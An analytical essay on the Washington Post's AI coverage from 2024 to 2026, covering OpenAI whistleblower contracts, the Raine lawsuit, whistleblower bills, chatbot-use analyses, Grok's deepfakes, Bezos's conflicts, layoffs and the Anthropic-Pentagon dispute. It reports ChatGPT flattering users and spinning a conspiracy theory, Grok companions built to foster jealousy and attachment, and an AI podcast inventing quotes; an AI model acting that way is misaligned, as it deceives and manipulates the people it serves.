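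The relevant regulation, SEC Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission. Sayidali and colleagues explain that imposing a silencing agreement breaks the rule even if the agreement never silences anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule is narrower than the Post's headline suggests, because it protects only reports to the SEC about securities law. An employee worried that a model could help someone make a weapon might have nothing of that kind to report.

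OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that "our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. She did not address the consent requirement or the waiver of awards. A policy that protects disclosures does not cancel contract terms that restrict them, and changing the exit terms in 2024 would not undo a violation that occurred when employees signed the old ones. If the letter describes the contracts accurately, the whistleblowers seem to have had a strong case.

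The Post's account of the contracts came from the whistleblowers' letter and their lawyer, Stephen Kohn. Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the reporters could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

### The senators' letters

On 22 July Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators sent Altman 12 questions. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) cited both Post stories, along with articles from the New York Times, Vox and Fortune. It cited the story about the tests in a question about whether independent experts could examine OpenAI's models before release. The senators also asked whether the company would give the government its next major model to test, whether it would honour the computing pledge, and whether it could stop critics from selling their shares. That power matters because employees of a private company often have few other chances to sell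 their equity.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied at the end of the month. According to NDTV (2024), he said the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former staff, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. He also said OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research over several years. Altman then described the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". A pledge that broad is easier to meet than one that reserves computing power for a single team studying the most dangerous future systems. He added that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model.

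Grassley (2024) wrote separately on 1 August with three questions. The most pointed was how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answer would have shown how the alleged consent rule worked in practice. He also asked about any SEC investigations.

In his letter, Grassley misreported the Post's story about the tests. He wrote that it quoted "multiple employees admitting OpenAI 'squeezed' and 'skirted' safety protocols". Both words came from one person, a representative of the preparedness team, who used "squeezed" to describe the timing and "skirted" only in a denial. Grassley also wrote that, according to the article, the incident had prompted employees to speak out. The article mentions the June open letter directly after the staff's dismay about the tests, but does not say that one caused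 the other.

Grassley was also less independent of the coverage than his letter might suggest. His office supplied the document behind the second Post story, and he commented in that story before citing it to OpenAI as a sign of the problem.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they argue that the company released GPT-4o in a defective state. Part of that argument is headed "The Seven-Day Safety Review That Failed Adam".

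The parents allege that Altman learned Google would unveil a new model on 14 May 2024 and moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May. They say OpenAI then compressed "months of planned safety evaluation into just one week, according to reports", and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The Post's article supports the claim that testing took one week, but it does not mention Google's launch, months of planned evaluation or Altman overruling his staff. The complaint does not identify the "reports". These other allegations may still be true, since the lawyers could have other sources, but the Post's reporting is not evidence for them.

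Where the complaint follows the Post, it makes the account harsher. The Raines' lawyers attribute the phrase "vaunted new preparedness protocol" to employees, but it was the reporters' own. They leave out the fallback plan and the staff's expectation that GPT-4o would pass. They also claim that the launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of top safety researchers, although Sutskever had been absent from OpenAI since November 2023. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) traces the remark about the party to the Post.

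More importantly, preparedness tests measure catastrophic risks, so a second or third week of hacking exercises and biology questions would not have revealed how GPT-4o responded to a suicidal teenager over several months. The Raines also cite OpenAI's later figures, which are better evidence of that. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions perfectly when testers sent single messages, but its success rate fell to 73.5 percent in longer conversations.

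Courts have yet to resolve many such claims. On 1 December 2026, the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits against the company, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described families still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

### Whistleblower legislation

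Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, with Schatz among five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would fill the gap that the June 2024 signatories complained about. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the danger is illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects safety disclosures only when the risk passes a much higher threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

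A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it reached no decision within 180 days, sue in federal court. Workers who won would get their jobs back, double back pay and their legal costs. No contract could waive these rights.

The Act protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people with authority inside the company, but not reports to journalists. It would not have covered the three people's disclosures to the Post about the GPT-4o tests. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to add protection for public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. It also wants a ban on silencing agreements, modelled on Rule 21F-17. Under the current bill, an employee could defeat such an agreement after speaking up, but the company could still use it to frighten others into silence.

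The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, according to wtfvote.us's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no action after the day the bill was introduced.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed one version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee another. It compares the two versions' Asia provisions and does not show whether either contains the amendment.

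### Suchir Balaji and the 2026 firing

Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in October 2024 that the company had broken copyright law when it gathered data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI rejects the allegation. Balaji died in San Francisco the next month, aged 26. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. His death is not evidence for or against his copyright claim.

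In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. This account comes from Sayidali and colleagues, including Koch, the founder of AIWI, who are campaigning for stronger legislation. They concede that the timing does not prove retaliation, but complain that almost nobody in her position could prove it.

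Grassley's bill would make that easier, because it uses the burden of proof from a law for airline workers. An employee would have to show only that her report contributed to the firing. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

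## Chatbot harms, the paper's ties to AI companies and the layoffs, 2025 and 2026

Most of the Post's main stories about OpenAI and Google relied on people inside the companies. Once hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, reporters could also study the conversations. The Post did this in 2024 and again in November 2025, with two very different collections.

### What people typed

Jeremy B. Merrill and Rachel Lerman based the 2024 analysis on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations from the Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers had also rebuilt C4. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildChat* how they put two free chatbots online, both running on OpenAI's models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to let researchers record and publish what they wrote. In a little over a year, the researchers collected about a million conversations from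 some 205,000 IP addresses.

The Post took nearly 200,000 of the English conversations and kept only the first prompt each user sent each day, leaving nearly 40,000, according to beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*. This kept a few heavy users from dominating the results. The reporters then sorted a random sample of 458 prompts. Willison, in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, gives the main categories: 21 percent creative writing and role-play, 18 percent homework, 17 percent searches and other inquiries, 15 percent work and 7 percent coding. VICE reported that about 7 percent of conversations sought sexual content.

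With 458 prompts, the margin of error for the larger categories is nearly four percentage points, so the sample is too small to show whether creative writing was more common than homework. The choice of categories matters even more. Zhao and colleagues used software to sort 1,000 WildChat conversations, and it put 61.9 percent of them under "assisting or creative writing", a label that probably covers much of what the Post counted as homework or work.

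The Post told readers that researchers considered these conversations largely representative of how people use chatbots, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) says they are not. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so their users were probably more technical than most chatbot users. Free access without a login may also have attracted people from countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test the chatbots' limits with explicit requests.

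The figure for sexual content is therefore the least safe to generalise. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6.05 percent of user messages in WildChat, mostly for sexual content, but only 0.16 percent in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. People evidently ask for different things when their requests aren't tied to an account, and they are selective about which conversations they share.

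The Post's second collection consisted of 47,000 shared ChatGPT conversations from June 2024 to August 2025, according to Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* (2025). Users had created links to the conversations, and the Internet Archive had saved the pages. Some users may not have known that their chats could be saved this way. The chats contained hundreds of email addresses, dozens of phone numbers, and family details that people had typed in while seeking legal advice. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes a researcher's discovery of a larger set on the same archive, which included conversations with other chatbots.

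The most quoted finding was that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* reports that the Post counted about 17,500 replies that began by affirming what the user had written. The count alone doesn't show that ChatGPT flattered people, because "yes" is often right, and the Post would need to know how often it was wrong. The individual transcripts are better evidence that the problem exists, but they don't show how common it is. In one, a user hinted at a link between Google's parent company and the film *Monsters, Inc.*, and ChatGPT replied with a conspiracy theory that the film was an allegory revealing a "corporate New World Order".

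About 10 percent of the chats involved emotions, role-play or a search for company. OpenAI had put emotional conversations at under 3 percent, but it counted messages rather than chats, the Post's category was broader, and the Post's sample contained only chats that people had chosen to share. Both figures can therefore be right, and neither measures how many people depend on a chatbot. The Post wrote that users were "overwhelmingly turning to the chatbot for advice and companionship", but companionship accounted for at most about 10 percent of the chats, so the claim must rest almost entirely on advice.

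OpenAI knows much more about its users than any outsider does. De Vynck's Post article *ChatGPT’s most searched* covered the company's first detailed study of them. The study found that most requests had nothing to do with work, which supports the other half of the Post's claim, that people were not mainly using ChatGPT for productivity.

The analysis of shared chats appeared less than three months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. Lee Rainie, who studies technology's social effects at Elon University, told the Post that ChatGPT appeared to be "trained to further or deepen the relationship". Rainie was inferring this from transcripts, but the Post soon obtained the actual instructions for another company's chatbot.

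### Grok

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which is also built into his social network X. In January 2026 Grok produced a wave of images that undressed real women or put them in sexual poses. The next month, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin described what had happened inside the company before the images appeared. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents.

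One document was a waiver warning staff who trained Grok that they would have to work with sexual and violent material. Others contained the instructions for Grok's "companions", characters that users could talk to. The instructions for Ani, an anime-style woman, said she was "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and expected "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion was instructed to create a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now". According to two of the former employees, Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot.

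This is unusually direct evidence that a company designed a chatbot to make people emotionally attached to it. The case that the same push led to the undressing images is more circumstantial and depends on former employees, who said that xAI dropped its advice to skip sexual material in training and that X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers about the image tools. Two people said that xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. One worker's impression was that Grok complied with about 90 percent of the requests to undress someone.

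A deepfake is a realistic fake image or recording of a real person, and by December 2025 anyone with an X account could make one by asking Grok to edit a photograph. Sites usually catch child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, so they don't automatically detect newly edited ones.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This doesn't contradict the estimate, because a sexualised image need not show nudity. Neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions. X said it would block such images of real people where they were illegal, but the Post found that American users could still make them in the Grok app.

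California, Britain and the European Commission had opened investigations before the article appeared, so it did not prompt them. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February (Branch, 2026, *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*), and Democrats in Congress wrote to Musk later that month (Salcedo, 2026, *Musk Queried by Democrats Over Grok’s Role in Explicit Content*). Months after xAI's promises, WIRED still found sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

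### Bezos, Amazon and OpenAI

A conflict of interest exists when someone with power over a decision could gain from it, even if that prospect doesn't influence them. By that standard, the Post has several conflicts over AI. Bezos is Amazon's executive chairman and largest shareholder. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and is one of the world's largest operators of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. OpenAI has committed $138 billion to Amazon's cloud business over several years, according to Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026). Bezos therefore stands to gain if either company succeeds, although they are rivals.

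The Post itself also made a deal in 2025 with OpenAI, which pays to show the paper's articles and links in ChatGPT when users ask about the news.

Evidence that these interests changed a news story is much harder to find. According to GeekWire, Caroline O'Donovan covered Amazon for the Post for almost four years and said on X that readers were often surprised by how closely the paper covered the company. The Post published its unflattering analysis of ChatGPT the same year it made its deal with OpenAI. Folkenflik (2025) found in *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure* that reporters still routinely told readers about Bezos's interests.

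Bezos's documented interventions concern the opinion section. In 2024 he blocked the paper's endorsement of Kamala Harris for president, and in 2025 he gave the section a new direction. Neither Folkenflik nor Washingtonian describes a case in which he altered a news story. This is only partly reassuring, because reporters may avoid proposing stories that conflict with an owner's interests, and that leaves no record.

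### The opinion pages

On 25 July 2024 the Post published an op-ed by Sam Altman. Three days earlier, five senators had written to him about the safety tests and contracts that the paper's reporters had described. Altman argued that the United States should lead a coalition of democracies to keep authoritarian governments from controlling AI. A newspaper can reasonably print the views of a man it is investigating, but readers learned little from the piece about how his company tested its models.

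Bezos announced in February 2025 that the opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views to other publications. The section's head and several columnists resigned. That summer Bezos brought in a new editor, Adam O'Neal.

Paul Farhi, a Post reporter for 35 years, looked at the section's treatment of data centres for Washingtonian in June 2026. He found no editorial or column from the previous six months that opposed building them. Some of the favourable pieces mentioned that Bezos owned the Post, but many did not. An 8 June editorial that attacked politicians who resisted new projects did not say that Bezos had an interest in them. Writers mentioned the OpenAI deal even less often, including in columns about ChatGPT.

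Folkenflik had also found the previous October that three Post editorials in two weeks had taken positions that suited Bezos's businesses without disclosing the connection. One backed small nuclear reactors, after Amazon had bought a stake in a company developing them to power its data centres. Another urged Washington, D.C., to speed up its approval of self-driving cars, less than three weeks after Amazon's self-driving company had named the city as its next market. The third defended President Trump's demolition of the White House's East Wing to make room for a ballroom that Amazon was helping to fund. The Post added a disclosure to the third editorial after a journalism professor asked about it, but did not tell readers about the change.

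None of this shows that Bezos ordered a particular editorial. A section that exists to defend free markets would probably favour data centres whoever owned the paper. But Bezos set that purpose himself, and it doesn't explain the missing disclosures, which would have taken one sentence each. A Post spokesperson, Olivia Petersen, told Washingtonian that the paper aims to make his ownership clear in editorials that mention Amazon or Bezos "in a meaningful way". That rule doesn't cover editorials that help Amazon without mentioning it or Bezos.

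The Post's opinion pages have at least printed some criticism of the government's hands-off approach to AI regulation. In a guest column from May, *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* (Liccardo, 2026), Congressman Sam Liccardo objected that the Trump administration had proposed penalising states with AI safety rules while offering no federal substitute.

### The Post's own AI podcast

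The Post also makes AI products. In February 2025 it launched Ask The Post AI, which answers readers' questions about the news. That December it added Your Personal Podcast, in which computer-generated hosts discuss stories chosen based on what the user has read (OPB, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, 2025).

Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that staff had found misattributed and invented quotations within 48 hours. Sometimes the podcast presented a source's opinion as the paper's own. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us", and another editor wanted the Post to withdraw the product immediately.

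The company had known about the problem. Tani (2025), citing a copy of the results in *‘Iterate through’*, reported that between 68 and 84 percent of the scripts failed in three rounds of internal tests. The testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so these rates overstate the share with serious errors. The review concluded that further small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much, but it still recommended a launch. A spokesperson replied that the podcast was in beta, a public trial, and that the Post had labelled it as such.

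Seventeen months earlier, the Post had reported that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a launch date. The stakes were far lower with a podcast, which can't cause a catastrophe. On the other hand, GPT-4o passed its tests.

### The layoffs of 4 February 2026

On 4 February 2026 the Post cut a third of its workforce, according to Michigan Public's *Bezos orders deep job cuts at 'Washington Post'* (2026). GeekWire, citing the New York Times, reported cuts of about 30 percent, including more than 300 of roughly 800 journalists. The paper closed its sports and books sections and dismissed all its Middle East correspondents.

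The Post laid off several journalists who had covered technology. Tiku lost her job in the same month that the Grok investigation appeared. O'Donovan wrote that she had been laid off from "covering Amazon for Jeff Bezos's Washington Post", as quoted in Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Laid Off One Third of Its Staff* (2026). The Post also laid off Geoffrey Fowler, its technology columnist since 2017, and Heather Kelly, who wrote about technology in everyday life (Roush, *Tech reporter Kelly among Washington Post layoffs*, 2026). Fowler said the cuts had removed most of the San Francisco bureau, the office closest to the main AI companies.

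Matt Murray, the executive editor, said the Post had lost too much money for too long and was "too rooted in a different era". He told staff that traffic from online searches had fallen by nearly half in three years, partly because of generative AI. In the same email, he listed technology among the areas the paper would focus on, along with science, health, medicine, climate and business.

The cuts are hard to reconcile with that list. CJR's *What the Post Cuts Will Do* (2026) reported that the Post dismissed nine of its 14 health reporters and about 14 people from its climate team, where five or six remained. Sarah Kaplan, a climate reporter and union steward, said Murray had not explained how a much smaller newsroom could produce the distinctive work he wanted.

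Critics also disputed the cause. Marty Baron, a former executive editor, accepted that the whole industry was struggling but blamed Bezos for making matters worse. At least 200,000 digital subscribers cancelled after Bezos blocked the paper's endorsement of Harris, and Folkenflik puts the number above 300,000. One employee complained in CJR's *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026) about money spent on "AI experiments that barely anyone has engaged with".

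Both explanations have some merit. The publisher, Will Lewis, had told staff in June 2024 that the Post had lost $177 million over two years, so it was in trouble before the endorsement decision. But the owner made that decision himself, and losing so many subscribers over it hurt a paper that was already losing money.

O'Donovan's dismissal is weak evidence that Bezos wanted to be rid of her, because the Post dismissed hundreds of people that day. Whatever the motive, it left the paper with less capacity to investigate Amazon. The Post continued to cover the company critically. On 7 June its front page carried a story about residents of a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, who opposed an Amazon data centre, and the story disclosed Bezos's connection.

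### Anthropic and the Pentagon

About three weeks after the layoffs, the Post had to cover a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an Amazon-backed company and OpenAI's main rival. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes" and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to bar Anthropic from defence work and to compel it to hand over its technology.

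The Post's article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, opens with a meeting between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to an unnamed defence official, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in effect that the Pentagon could call and Anthropic would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence.

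Semafor had the story first, as the Post acknowledged. Albergotti's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026) reported the accusation and the denial on 24 February. Albergotti dates the exchange to early December and describes hypersonic missiles, while the Post places it in January and describes an intercontinental ballistic missile. Michael may have raised the scenario more than once, or someone may have misremembered.

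Neither article cites a recording or a named witness for Amodei's words, and the official had an interest in making Anthropic look unreasonable. Anthropic's spokesman denied the account, telling Albergotti that every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence, which the drafts could prove or disprove. If the drafts match his description, the anecdote is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have permitted, even if Amodei did give a clumsy answer.

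The Post also reports in the article that Amazon's long-standing cloud contracts with the intelligence agencies eased Anthropic's way into classified systems. According to two unnamed people, Anthropic had also sought investment from a firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, and the firm turned it down. The Post discloses both Bezos's ownership of the paper and its partnership with OpenAI. The first tie could incline the paper towards Anthropic and the second against it, since Amazon profits if Anthropic does well and OpenAI competes with Anthropic. The article doesn't noticeably favour either AI company.

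Trump then ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. But as Liccardo pointed out in his column that May, the National Security Agency was installing Anthropic's model on its classified networks while the Pentagon was removing it.
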